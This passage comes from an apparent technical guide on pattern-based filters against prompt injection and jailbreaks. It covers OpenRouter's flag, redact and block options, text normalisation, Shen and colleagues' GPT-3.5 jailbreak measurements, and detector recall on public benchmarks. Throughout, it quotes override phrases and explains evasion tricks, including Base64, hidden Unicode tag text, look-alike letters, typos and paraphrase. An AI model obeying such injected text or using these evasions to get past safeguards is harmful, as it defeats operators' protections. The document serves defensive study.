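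Pattern matching works better on special markers than on prose, because each marker has one exact spelling and the software that converts text to tokens won't recognise a rough paraphrase of it. The case for the five rules on imitation labels is weaker. A line that begins with the word "System" and a colon is ordinary text styled as a label, and other text in the same style could cause the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

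### Flag, redact or block

OpenRouter's customers choose one of three actions for the filter to take after a match.

If the operator chooses to flag, OpenRouter records the match and sends the message to the model unchanged. This gives no protection, but it shows the operator which rules match real traffic and how often they are wrong. OpenRouter recommends starting with flagging and switching to a stricter action once the false positive rate is acceptable.

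When set to redact, OpenRouter replaces the matched words with the label `[PROMPT_INJECTION]` and forwards the rest. The OWASP code has a similar function, which inserts `[FILTERED]`. It turns one of the cheat sheet's test phrases into "[FILTERED]. Show me your instructions", which removes the false claim but leaves the request.

Redaction has a serious weakness against long jailbreaks. In a developer-mode prompt, it might remove one sentence but leave the ban on refusing and the request for a labelled second answer. According to Wei and colleagues, those parts account for much of the jailbreak's effect. Redaction makes more sense when most of the text is useful, such as a long web page where someone has planted text containing a single known phrase. Even then, the rest of the planted text reaches the model.

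Redaction also matches slightly less text than flagging or blocking. When an application sends a message in several pieces, OpenRouter joins them before deciding whether to flag or block, but checks each piece separately when redacting.

If customers choose to block, OpenRouter rejects the entire request with a 403 ("forbidden") error, and the model receives nothing. The application then has to handle what the user sees. Blocking is the only one of the three actions that reliably stops a long prompt after a single match. It is also the most disruptive when the rule is wrong, because marking the match as a mistake afterwards doesn't restore the request.

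More than one set of rules can apply to the same request, such as one for the whole company and another for a particular application. The strictest action then applies, with block ahead of redact and redact ahead of flag. An operator running a flag-only trial may therefore find that another, stricter rule set still blocks requests.

Other products offer much the same choices. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy* also returns a 403 on a match, and Cloudera lets operators either block a message or replace the matched text with asterisks. OWASP's pipeline does both. It rejects matching messages first, so the later replacement step changes something only if cleaning up the text (by removing repeated characters, for instance) reveals a listed phrase.

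### What the filter scans

A rule can only match text that the filter examines. By default, OpenRouter scans the text of every message in a request, including the system prompt, the model's earlier answers and the results of tools. It also scans the arguments that the model passes to tools, provided that the application sends them as a string. In an earlier edition of the guide, OpenRouter wrote that it checked all "user-supplied" content, which left it unclear whether tool results counted.

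The difference would matter to the online bookshop, where the planted review reaches the model as a tool result. An operator can restrict the scan to user messages, and the filter would then never examine the review. By default, the filter would scan the review but probably find no match, because a request to recommend another shop needn't use any of the list's famous phrases about modes, instructions or rules.

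Scanning everything, including the system prompt, can block legitimate requests. If an operator's system prompt warns the model not to obey anyone who tells it to "ignore previous instructions", the warning itself matches OpenRouter's first rule. With blocking on, every request from the application would fail, including harmless customer questions. The operator could reword the warning, exempt the phrase or scan only user messages, but scanning only user messages would leave tool results unchecked.

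Earlier messages in a conversation can cause a similar problem. A chat application usually sends the conversation so far with each new message, because the model keeps no memory between requests. If the application leaves a blocked message in that history, the filter will match it again next time and reject a harmless follow-up. The application has to delete the blocked message or start a new conversation.

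Even with the default setting, the filter passes images, audio and attached files through unscanned. It also forwards several special fields without inspecting them, including the reasoning text that some models write before their answers. Certain blocks in a provider's own format, such as Anthropic's blocks for search results and documents, also go unscanned. OpenRouter says this list of exceptions is incomplete.

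So if the bookshop used a provider's built-in web search instead of its own tool, the reviews could reach the model in a form the filter doesn't scan. An operator who turns on the default scan might easily assume that "every message" includes everything the model receives.

### Why matching is cheap

Checking a message against a pattern list doesn't require a second model. The program only compares characters, which computers do very quickly. OpenRouter doesn't charge for its filter and says it adds minimal delay, because the matching happens locally before the request goes to the model's provider. Blocking can also save money, since the operator doesn't pay for a model to answer a rejected message.

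Search time depends on the software that runs the rules. MuleSoft uses a regex engine that guarantees linear-time matching, so a message twice as long takes at most about twice as long to search.

Many other engines backtrack. When a partial match fails, they go back and try other ways of dividing the text among the repeated parts of the rule. This is usually harmless, but it can be extremely slow if one repetition is inside another. Take the rule `(a+)+b`, which matches one or more groups of a's followed by a b. A run of 30 a's can be divided into groups in 2²⁹ ways, or more than 500 million. If no b follows, a simple backtracking engine may try them all.

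An attacker who finds such a rule can tie up a server with one short message. The Open Source Security Foundation warns developers about this "regular expression denial of service" in *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation*. None of the four OWASP rules has one repetition inside another, so they don't have this problem. It becomes more likely as people extend a list in a hurry, but a linear-time engine removes the danger no matter who writes the rules.

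### Why matching is auditable

Each of OpenRouter's rules has a name, a formula and a one-line description of its purpose. If a customer complains about a rejected message, the operator can look up which rule matched, point to the words responsible, and run the same text through the rule again with the same result. Customers can also report a particular rule as mistaken, even when several matched the same message.

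People can also check the rules before anyone uses them. For example, the spelling check in the OWASP code has a mistake. It compares each word in a message with "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete" and "system", and reports a match if the two have the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between in any order. A correctly spelled word also meets these conditions, so the filter as printed blocks "How do I delete my account?" A developer can fix this by making the check skip exact matches.

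The mistake is easy to find because the whole method fits on a page, but that helps little if nobody checks it. A developer who copied the class into a working product would soon get complaints from customers.

Attackers can also read a published list and learn exactly which words to avoid. This may matter less than it seems, because the listed phrases are already well known and an attacker who is refused can try other words. An operator can add private rules based on attacks in its own logs, but outsiders cannot review those rules.

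### "A filter, not a security boundary"

OpenRouter calls pattern screening "a filter, not a security boundary". Screening makes a known injection less likely to reach the model, but it doesn't make it safe to give the model broad permissions. OpenRouter added this statement recently. In the earlier edition, it said only that regex detection was not exhaustive and might miss sophisticated or new techniques. Zeph's code contains a similar warning and a list of known weaknesses, including attacks in languages other than English.

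A security boundary has to hold whatever the attacker writes. If the bookshop's assistant can look up orders but has no tool for issuing refunds, even a persuasive message that gets past the filter can't make it issue one. OpenRouter therefore tells its customers to check permissions and require human approval where tools run, and to give the model only the data and actions that a request needs.

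That advice works best against injections that try to make the model take an action. It helps less against many jailbreaks, where the forbidden answer is itself the harm and the model needs no tool to write it. If such a prompt gets past the pattern list, the operator has to rely on the model's refusal or on a filter that checks the answer.

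## Undoing typos, encodings and look-alike letters before matching

A regex compares characters, so a rule for "ignore" misses "ignroe", which people and language models can still read. Filters therefore normalise text, converting it to a standard form before the rules run. The simplest example is ignoring capital letters.

OpenRouter added its filter's checks for disguised text in stages. *Guardrails* (Moberg, 2026), a late-May post on OpenRouter's site, listed three: scrambled letters, encodings and spaced-out letters. The current guide adds misspelled phrases and disguised Unicode characters.

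### Normalising a copy

OpenRouter scans normalised copies of each message alongside the original, and normalisation never changes the text that the model receives. This is better than sending the normalised text to the model, as the sample code in OWASP's cheat sheet does, because normalisation can damage ordinary messages. One function in that code replaces every stretch of white space with a single space, which removes the line breaks from a poem and the indentation from a computer program. It also reduces any character that occurs four or more times in a row to one. This would turn "ignoooore" back into "ignore", but it would also turn 10000 into 10, so a customer who asks about an order for 10000 yen would get an answer about 10 yen.

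A match found in a copy of the text has no exact position in the original, so if the operator has chosen redaction, OpenRouter replaces the whole piece of text that contained the match. In the arguments of a tool call, it replaces every text value, including those that matched nothing. For example, if the bookshop's assistant had searched the stock database for a title and an author, a disguised phrase in the title would also erase the author from the record of the call that the model sees.

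### Base64 and hexadecimal

Base64 encodes plain English text three characters at a time. A computer stores "Ign" as the numbers 73, 103 and 110, which make 24 binary digits. Base64 splits these into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters, giving "SWdu". Hexadecimal writes each letter as two digits, so "ignore" becomes `69 67 6e 6f 72 65`.

OpenRouter decodes Base64 text and searches the result for keywords. Adding encoded phrases to the pattern list would work badly, because Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the encoded form of a word depends on how many characters come before it as well as on its capitalization. An earlier edition of OpenRouter's guide lists six keywords: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "system" and "prompt".

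A single keyword is much weaker evidence than the phrases the ordinary rules require. Relying on one probably does little harm at a bookshop, where customers rarely type Base64. But at a software company, someone might paste an encoded settings file that mentions the operating system, and the filter, as the guide describes it, would flag that file.

OWASP's test phrases include "Ignore all previous instructions" in Base64. The OWASP filter misses it because the code has no decoding step, although the cheat sheet advises developers to decode suspicious content. Encoding a prompt helps an attacker only if the model can decode it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't in Wei and colleagues' tests, so decoding checks matter more with more capable models.

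### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. Software compares these numbers, and characters that look the same on screen can have different ones. For example, the Latin "i" is 0069 in hexadecimal, while the Cyrillic "і" is 0456. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, calls visually similar or identical characters homoglyphs.

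OpenRouter undoes several kinds of disguise:

| Disguise | How the filter undoes it |
|---|---|
| An invisible character inside "ignore" | Removes the character |
| Invisible characters instead of spaces between words | Treats them as spaces in a second copy |
| Fullwidth or mathematical letters | Applies NFKC normalisation |
| A bracketed letter stored as one character | Applies NFKC, then drops the brackets |
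| An accent on a letter | Removes the accent |
| A Cyrillic or Greek look-alike | Replaces it with the Latin letter |
| "ign ore" | Joins fragments that spell a word used in the rules |

The filter needs two copies of the text to handle invisible characters, because they may either split a word or stand between two words. Removing them restores a split word but runs separate words together, and most of the rules require gaps between words.

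NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms, replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants, such as the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, with their ordinary versions. It keeps accents, and it leaves the Cyrillic "і" alone because that letter belongs to a different alphabet. The filter therefore needs a separate step to remove accents and another to replace look-alike letters using a table. OpenRouter's short table covers only letters that look identical to Latin ones, so a merely similar letter can still get through.

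Unicode also has a block of invisible "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters. Someone can use them to write a sentence that a model can read but a person can't see. OpenRouter's filter decodes such text and reports it even when no rule matches, since there is little innocent reason to send it. The filter lets through the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. It still decodes the letters in other flags, in case someone has hidden a phrase in a fake one.

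Ordinary Russian, Greek or Japanese text doesn't trigger these checks by itself, because replacing a few letters in a Russian sentence doesn't produce an English phrase from the list. Removing accents is a little riskier. One rule for forged labels matches any line that starts with "System:", so once accents are removed it also matches "Systém:", which might begin an ordinary Czech line about a computer.

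### Letters with spaces between them

To catch text typed with a space after every letter, OpenRouter collapses the spaces and runs all its rules again. The rules still need gaps between words, so this works best if the writer made those gaps wider, as in the example in OpenRouter's earlier guide.

Another regex filter, described in PromptShield's manual *Injection Pattern Detector*, instead removes all punctuation and spaces, converts the text to lower case, and looks for phrases such as "ignorepreviousinstructions". This catches a phrase however its letters are spaced. But it would be a bad way to search for short names, because without spaces "and another" contains "dan". PromptShield's four rules all look for longer phrases, which are much less likely to appear by accident.

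### Counting edits

A filter can recognise a misspelling by its edit distance, the number of changes that separate it from a listed word. The Levenshtein distance, which Shen and colleagues used to group jailbreaks, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions. ThreatSTOP, a security company, uses it to find imitation web addresses such as "paypai.com", which is one substitution away from "paypal.com".

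"Ignroe" and "ignore" share their first three letters and their last, so only "ro" and "or" need comparing. Each cell in this table is the fewest edits needed to turn the side letters up to that row into the top letters up to that column.

| | nothing | o | or |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ro | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A program fills in each cell with the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus one (for a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (for an insertion), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus one if the letters for that row and column differ (for a substitution). The bottom right cell gives a distance of 2. The two edits could be, for example, changing the r to an o and the o to an r.

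The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one edit. If the two strings end in the same two letters but in opposite order, the program can take the value from the cell two rows up and two columns left and add one. Here that gives a distance of 0 + 1 = 1.

A filter that allows for typos has to limit how many edits a match can contain. Swapping two adjacent letters is a common typing mistake. If the filter counts a swap as two edits instead of one, it needs a limit of two to catch "ignroe", and it will then also match many more real words. Even a limit of one is quite loose for single words, since "ignored" is one edit from "ignore", "revel" is one from "reveal", and "systemd", a component of Linux, is one from "system".

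### Scrambled middle letters

People can often read a word whose middle letters are out of order, which is called typoglycemia. The spelling check in OWASP's code looks for such words by sorting the middle letters of two words alphabetically and comparing the results, rather than by counting edits. For example, the middle letters of "ignroe" and "ignore" both sort to "gnor".

One comparison covers every order of a word's middle letters. Those letters can be scrambled in 23 ways in "ignore" and 907,199 ways in "instructions". The latter is on OpenRouter's earlier list of eight words to check this way. A thorough scramble can be many edits from the original word, so a small limit on edit distance would miss most scrambles.

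But the helper function's test misses words with a letter added or dropped, such as "delte", and words with the wrong last letter, such as "systme". Both are among OWASP's examples of scrambled words.

The function also matches correct spellings, so the filter bans six ordinary words and would block a bookshop customer's message "Please ignore my last message".

The mistake also makes the filter look better in testing. It catches eight of the cheat sheet's 14 test phrases, but two of those eight contain no misspelling and match no regex. The filter blocks them only because they contain the correctly spelled word "ignore". If a developer fixes the function to skip exact matches, the filter catches only six.

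Another fix is to correct the spelling first and then apply the ordinary rules, so that a correctly spelled word isn't flagged on its own. An early script from Open Identity Platform seems to do this. Its `normalize` function checks longer words against seven keywords.

Open Identity Platform's *Class TypoglycemiaDetector* documents a later version that limits the Damerau–Levenshtein distance to avoid confusing real words that are scrambles of each other. The documentation's example, "satin" and "saint", doesn't need the limit, because the words end in different letters and the scrambling test would already tell them apart. "Trial" and "trail" do pass that test, but they are only one swap apart, just like "ignroe" and "ignore", so no useful limit could separate them. The limit mostly rejects heavy scrambles, including some that the filter is supposed to catch. "Drsreigad", which the documentation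 lists as a disguise for "disregard", is three edits away, so a limit of two would let it through.

### Correcting a whole phrase

Developers can also write misspellings into the rules. OpenRouter's rule against revealing the prompt matches "systme" and "sysetm" as well as "system". Listing misspellings quickly becomes impractical, because "ignore" alone has 337 that are one edit away, even with only the letters a to z.

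OpenRouter's newer check handles misspellings more generally. It looks for groups of words shaped like a listed phrase. In certain positions, it accepts a word with one edit or a scrambled middle, but the other words must be exact. It then corrects the spelling and reports the phrase only if the corrected version matches an existing rule. "1gnore previous instructions" becomes "ignore previous instructions", which is on the list. "Skip the securty rules for now" becomes a correctly spelled sentence that no rule covers, so the check doesn't report it.

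The final comparison prevents the filter from blocking a misspelling such as "securty" when the correct spelling would have got through. Such a block might otherwise happen, and it would baffle users and leave the operator with no rule to justify it. The comparison also prevents the false alarms that a one-edit limit would cause on single words such as "systemd", which is close to a keyword but isn't part of a listed phrase. If OpenRouter adds a rule later, the filter may also detect misspelled versions of the new phrase, provided that the check looks for phrases of that shape.

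However, the older check for scrambled words still runs separately and doesn't require a complete phrase. According to OpenRouter's description, it could flag "please deltee my account" even though no rule matches the correctly spelled request. An operator who sees false alarms from misspellings should therefore look at which check reported them.

### Reworded text

Attackers can automate disguises by generating many variations of a prompt, for instance by changing its capitals, spacing or word order, until one works. OWASP cites research by Hughes and colleagues in which this succeeded, with enough attempts, 89% of the time on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Normalisation makes some of these variations useless against a pattern list. If a thousand versions of a phrase differ only in their capitals and spacing, a filter that undoes both reduces them all to the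 same phrase. Normalisation doesn't undo changes to the word order or the words themselves.

These steps recover characters but don't detect rewording. PromptShield states that its detector doesn't interpret intent. A slide deck published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, lists paraphrasing and synonyms as ways around keyword and regex lists. Normalisation can't help the library's rule catch "When do you open?" because every word is already spelled correctly in ordinary letters.

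## ChatGPT's November 2023 safeguard and the paraphrase test

In late 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 that refused most of the well-known jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues altered the refused prompts slightly and tried them again, which gives some idea of how much rewording matters.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI gives developers access to dated versions of its models, called snapshots, so researchers can run the same test on an old version and a new one. Shen and colleagues put their forbidden questions to three snapshots of GPT-3.5, both plainly and with jailbreaks attached. These are the attack success rates:

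| Snapshot (2023) | No jailbreak | 11 largest families, average | 11 largest families, best | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Little changed between March and June, although the famous prompts were very easy to find by then. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, "Dev Mode v2" was the most popular prompt on JailbreakChat on 9 June, four days before the date of the June snapshot.

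In November most of the old prompts stopped working. Of the 55 prompts from the largest families, 39 now succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. Three prompts from smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Without a jailbreak, the model answered about 41% of the forbidden questions in all three snapshots. If it had become more cautious about harmful topics in general, it would have refused more of these plain questions too. By November, the model was about four times as likely to answer a forbidden question asked plainly as one with a typical famous jailbreak attached.

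The averages also fit a safeguard that blocks a given prompt either completely or not at all. In March, 37 of the 55 prompts had succeeded more than 80% of the time, including 15 that succeeded more than 95% of the time. That leaves the other 18 with an average of at most 32%. If the November model had refused every request that used one of the 37 strong prompts and treated the 18 weak ones as before, the overall average would have been at most 10.6%. The measured average was 10.3%. This may be a coincidence, since the averages don't show which prompts kept working.

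### Refusing to add one and one

Shen and colleagues next attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and the model still refused to answer. Nobody trains a model to refuse simple arithmetic, so the jailbreak text must have triggered the refusal. The researchers inferred that OpenAI might have added an unannounced safeguard against jailbreaks.

The arithmetic question also rules out the explanation that the model resisted more jailbreaks because it had become worse at following instructions. A long jailbreak works only if the model follows its instructions, so a model that had become worse at this would fall for fewer of them, but it would also ignore the jailbreak around the arithmetic question and answer "2".

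The refusals could have come from a filter in front of the model or from the model's training. Training against role-play apparently had the same effect on Claude v1.3 in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Shen and colleagues don't say how many harmless questions they tried, so it isn't clear how consistently the model refused them.

### A filter or a retrained model?

Other tests of the November snapshot suggest that the model itself had changed, because it did much worse on a task that a jailbreak filter wouldn't make harder. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended) compared it with the June snapshot and one from January 2024. On a standard test of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the November snapshot scored 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for June and 74.2% for January. It often failed to give its answer in the required format.

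That doesn't prove the same change stopped the jailbreaks, because snapshots differ in many ways. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 became much better at telling prime numbers from composite ones between March and June. Its resistance to the old jailbreaks barely changed over the same period.

Liu and colleagues also tested the snapshots with three automated attacks. In two of them, a language model writes jailbreaks and revises them based on the target's answers. The third makes random changes to human-written templates. The November snapshot resisted these attacks better than the June and January snapshots. A list of famous prompts would do little to block text a program had just written, so the November snapshot seems to have resisted more than known wording.

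The weaker January result also fits retraining somewhat better than a filter. OpenAI could have kept a separate filter when it replaced the model, whereas a new round of training can easily lose what an earlier one achieved.

Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems made the November snapshot worse at ordinary tasks. They cite an OpenAI announcement about "GPTs", the company's name for custom versions of ChatGPT, but that announcement is weak evidence about a model that developers use directly.

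Liu and colleagues also found that the November snapshot refused more plain forbidden questions than the other two, while Shen and colleagues found almost no change. The two teams may disagree because they used different models to judge the answers. If Liu and colleagues are right, part of the drop in November came from greater caution in general.

### Altering the refused prompts

Shen and colleagues altered the jailbreaks by translating them into another language and back, having a language model reword them, or adding random typos. All three methods worked to some extent. Translation and rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 34% and 38%, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to between 60% and 71%. The results for typos were less regular:

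| Share of words with typos | Average success rate | Versions needed, on average | Best prompt's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | – | 47.7% |
| 1% | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% |

The third column gives the number of altered versions the researchers had to try before one did better than the original. The figures therefore describe what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a single alteration would usually achieve less. The most effective prompts needed only two or three versions.

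Repeating the same prompt can raise an attacker's chances of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers from open models to each unchanged request and reached a success rate of 50% under their stricter judge. A fairer test in 2023 would have given the original prompts as many tries as the altered ones. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 39%.

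Judging by the typo results, the safeguard probably didn't look for exact copies. A single typo turns a prompt into a different string, so an exact-match filter would have let through the first altered version of most prompts, but with 1% typos the researchers needed about nine versions.

A list of short phrases doesn't fit well either. If typos change 5% of words at random, a listed phrase of four words stays intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A two-word phrase such as "developer mode" stays intact about 90% of the time. If a prompt contains that phrase ten times, the chance that typos change every copy is less than one in ten billion. So a pattern list containing "developer mode" would still have blocked nearly all altered copies of such a prompt.

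Shen and colleagues don't report separate results for the altered developer-mode prompts, so this argument isn't conclusive. But the safeguard seems to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to known jailbreaks. That would be typical of a retrained model or of a trained classifier, which learns from examples.

### Why more typos lowered the average

Shen and colleagues don't explain why 10% typos worked less well on average than 5%. A likely reason is that typos have two opposing effects. More typos make the text look less like a known jailbreak, so the safeguard accepts it more often. But they also damage the instructions that make the jailbreak work, so the model may comply less often with the prompts that get through. The success rate against a filtered model is the product of these two rates, so it can rise at first and then fall as typos increase.

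The best prompt kept improving as the typo rate rose to 10%, so at least some prompts could tolerate the typos, though the average prompt apparently couldn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to understand some of Wei and colleagues' more complicated attacks, but those are much harder to read than text with a typo in every tenth word, so this is only a hint that the typos confused the model. The typos were random, and another set might have given a smaller gap.

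The same two factors help explain why the average never returned to March's 68.5%. The highest average was 38.8%. The safeguard may have let every altered prompt through, but the alterations weakened the prompts so that they worked only 38.8% of the time. Or the alterations may have done no damage, and the model would have complied 67.1% of the time, as in June, but the safeguard let through only 58% of the prompts (0.58 × 0.671 ≈ 0.39). A combination of the two is also possible, and the November model may also have been less likely to comply with prompts that got past the safeguard.

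Shen and colleagues do not report two tests that would have helped to settle this. The first is running the altered prompts on the June snapshot. If they had succeeded about 67% of the time there, the alterations could not have weakened them much. The second is attaching the altered prompts to "1 + 1" on the November snapshot, where an answer of "2" would suggest that the model no longer recognised the jailbreak.

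Judging errors matter most when success rates are low. Shen and colleagues used ChatGLM, a small open model, to judge the replies and gave it 15 worked examples. Its accuracy, precision and recall on the hand-labelled sample imply that it counted about one in seven failed attacks as successes. The true average in November may therefore have been well below 10.3%, although plain refusals are probably easier to judge than most failed attacks.

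The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. For attacks in languages with little training data, Nguyen and colleagues got a mean success rate of 96.0% by matching keywords in the replies and 2.7% by using a language model as a stricter judge. But Shen and colleagues describe a single judging method for their whole study, so the judge is unlikely to explain a fall from 67% to 10%.

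### Three filters that operators could add

Shen and colleagues also tested three external filters, none of them a pattern list, on GPT-3.5. They apparently used the March snapshot, on which the old jailbreaks still worked.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier that checks the model's reply for 11 kinds of harmful content, such as violence and hate. OpenChatKit's moderation model reads the question as well as the reply. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit has a language model check the question against the usage policy before the main model answers.

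| Filter | Average success rate, all jailbreaks | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | down 9.1 points | down 43.1 points |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | down 3.0 points | down 3.1 points |
| NeMo Guardrails | down 1.9 points | down 2.4 points |

The moderation endpoint was far more effective against the most effective jailbreak prompt than against the others. It reduced that prompt's success rate most on health questions, from 97.3% to 14.0%, but only from 100% to 80.7% on malware questions. This pattern is odd for a filter that detects content such as violence and hate.

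The filter may have been reacting to the tone of the replies. The best prompt and the best developer-mode prompt have the same overall score, 99.4%, so they may be the same prompt, and the typical developer-mode prompt tells the model to swear and be offensive. If the filter was catching medical advice because it was rude, the large reduction wouldn't carry over to jailbreaks that produce polite answers.

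Shen and colleagues suspect that the training examples limited all three filters. In one case, a user asked for examples of hate speech and ChatGPT suggested what kinds of slurs to use. This advice was harmful even though it contained no explicit hate speech.

For NeMo Guardrails, the researchers used the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 to check the questions. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker model may not recognise an attack that a stronger one can follow. In this test, the checking model was apparently the same as the one under attack and still stopped very little, so a model that falls for a jailbreak may well be bad at recognising one.

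Shen and colleagues don't report how often the filters blocked harmless messages, so an operator can't tell from these results whether even the 9.1-point reduction would be worth the false alarms.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies have tested newer models, but their numbers are hard to compare with those from 2023. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, including the one Shen and colleagues used. With the keyword-style scoring common at the time, changing only the length of the model's replies could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

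Comparisons within a single study are safer. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer models. But larger models could be more vulnerable to some attacks because they were better at carrying out complicated prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o resisted automated jailbreaks better than the two earlier snapshots. In the same study, Meta's smallest Llama 3 chat model resisted two of the three attacks better than the smallest Llama 2 chat model but did worse against the third.

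These results show how well newer models resist jailbreaks, but not whether they do so by recognising old wording. To find out, someone would need to test the same model with old prompts, altered copies of them, and harmless questions that have a jailbreak attached.

Copied prompts can still work on some newer models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested six models with 73 jailbreaks each, taken from or inspired by prompts on Reddit, Discord and other sources. Of the attempts that finished, 49 of 53 succeeded on Gemma 3 1B and 36 of 52 on Llama 3.2 3B, but only 8 of 55 on Qwen3 1.7B. About a quarter of the attempts on each of these three models timed out, so the exact rates are uncertain, but timeouts can't explain the whole difference between Gemma and Qwen.

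## Rule-based detection measured on public attack benchmarks

None of the filters that Shen and colleagues tested was a pattern list, so their results don't show how many attacks a set of rules catches by itself. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, measured this for prompt-shield, an open-source filter that he develops. (PromptShield's detector, which has just four rules, is a different filter.)

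The full tool combines rules with a trained classifier and some experimental detectors. Munirathinam switched those off for this test, which left 26 rule-based detectors, each for one kind of attack or disguise. He took attacks from three public benchmarks that he had not used to design the rules:

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attacks | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | A second task added to a harmless text | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
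| Garak, Nvidia's tool for testing models | Direct hijacks, and instructions hidden in documents | 5,968 | 3,294 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools | 2,108 | 1,796 | 85.2% |

The first benchmark comes from Liu and colleagues, but not the team that compared snapshots of GPT-3.5.

One independent researcher wrote the tool, chose the benchmarks and ran the tests, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he published his code, and many of the figures are unflattering. On prompt-shield's project page, *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, the counts for each attack type also add up to the totals.

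An attack counted as caught if the tool blocked it, flagged it or gave it a risk score of at least 0.5, so the share the tool would block may be lower. The test used no language model, so the figures measure recall and don't show how many of the missed attacks would have worked.

### Attacks with and without override words

Open-Prompt-Injection is the easiest of the three to interpret because it presents the same injected tasks in five templates. Munirathinam combined eight harmless texts with five injected tasks, which gave 40 attacks per template.

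| Template | What comes before the injected task | Caught, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | An order to ignore previous instructions | 40 |
| Combine | A false claim that the original task is finished, then the order to ignore | 40 |
| Fake completion | Only the false claim | 16 |
| Escape character | A line break | 16 |
| Naive | Nothing | 16 |

The rules caught every attack that contained the order to ignore and 40% of the others. The false claim and the line break did not affect detection.

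Three templates have exactly the same score, 16 out of 40, which is suspicious. The rules would produce that score if they matched two of the five injected tasks in all eight texts and never matched the other three. In that case, the 40% depends almost entirely on which five tasks he chose, and a sixth task would have moved it to either 33% or 50%.

In 510 of InjecAgent's attacks, text in a tool result tries to make an agent do something harmful. The rules caught 198 of these (38.8%). The benchmark also has a version of each attack with an override order in front, and the rules caught all 510 of those. They therefore caught 312 attacks only because of the added order.

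An attacker has little reason to add such an order if the model ignores it, as the models in the *AgentDyn* tests almost always did.

Garak's results vary more. These are the counts, with some similar tests combined:

| Attack | Caught | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in domain registration records | 834 | 848 | 98% |
| Direct hijacks with override wording | 1,218 | 1,536 | 79% |
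| Instructions in a CV | 386 | 512 | 75% |
| Instructions in a report | 220 | 512 | 43% |
| Instructions in a text to be translated | 408 | 1,024 | 40% |
| Instructions among factual snippets | 228 | 1,024 | 22% |
| Requests to translate text, meant to produce toxic output | 0 | 512 | 0% |

Munirathinam sorts the attacks from all three benchmarks by type. By his averages, the rules caught about 92% of attacks with explicit override wording and about 37% of attacks whose hidden instruction looks like an ordinary task. Weighting every attack equally gives 88% and 40%.

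He describes the lower result as a plateau at 35 to 45% and a structural ceiling for this kind of detection. "Ceiling" seems too strong. Individual Garak tests without override words ranged from 12% to 75%, so the plateau is an average of very different results, and more rules could presumably raise it. The gap between attacks with and without override words is better established, because it appears even when the rest of the attack is the same.

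Other detectors have a similar weakness. *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, found that some detectors caught attacks containing explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed when the instructions were not explicit.

### Why the rules caught nearly all data theft

The rules caught all 544 of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks, whether or not the attack included an override order. The project's page attributes this to its detectors for data exfiltration, web addresses and personal data. This makes sense, because an attacker has to tell the agent where to send the data, and an email or web address has a recognisable format however the rest of the sentence is worded.

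But harmless text contains addresses too. The domain records in Garak are "whois" entries, which list who registered a web domain and usually include contact details. A rule for personal data might well match such a record even if it contained no attack. Munirathinam doesn't report running the rules on clean records or on InjecAgent's tool results without the attacks, so it's unclear how much of the near-perfect score comes from recognising the attack.

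### One attack in sixty

Munirathinam also ran the same rules on the test portion of a dataset from deepset, a German AI company. The rules got an F1 of 0.033 on its 60 attacks and 56 harmless messages.

F1 can be calculated directly from the counts, which gives the same result as the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × caught attacks / (2 × caught attacks + false alarms + missed attacks).

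The rules caught one of the 60 attacks and raised no false alarms, so their F1 score was 2 / (2 + 0 + 59) = 2/61, or 0.033. Their recall was 1/60, or 1.7%. When a filter raises no false alarms and catches very few attacks, its F1 score is almost twice its recall.

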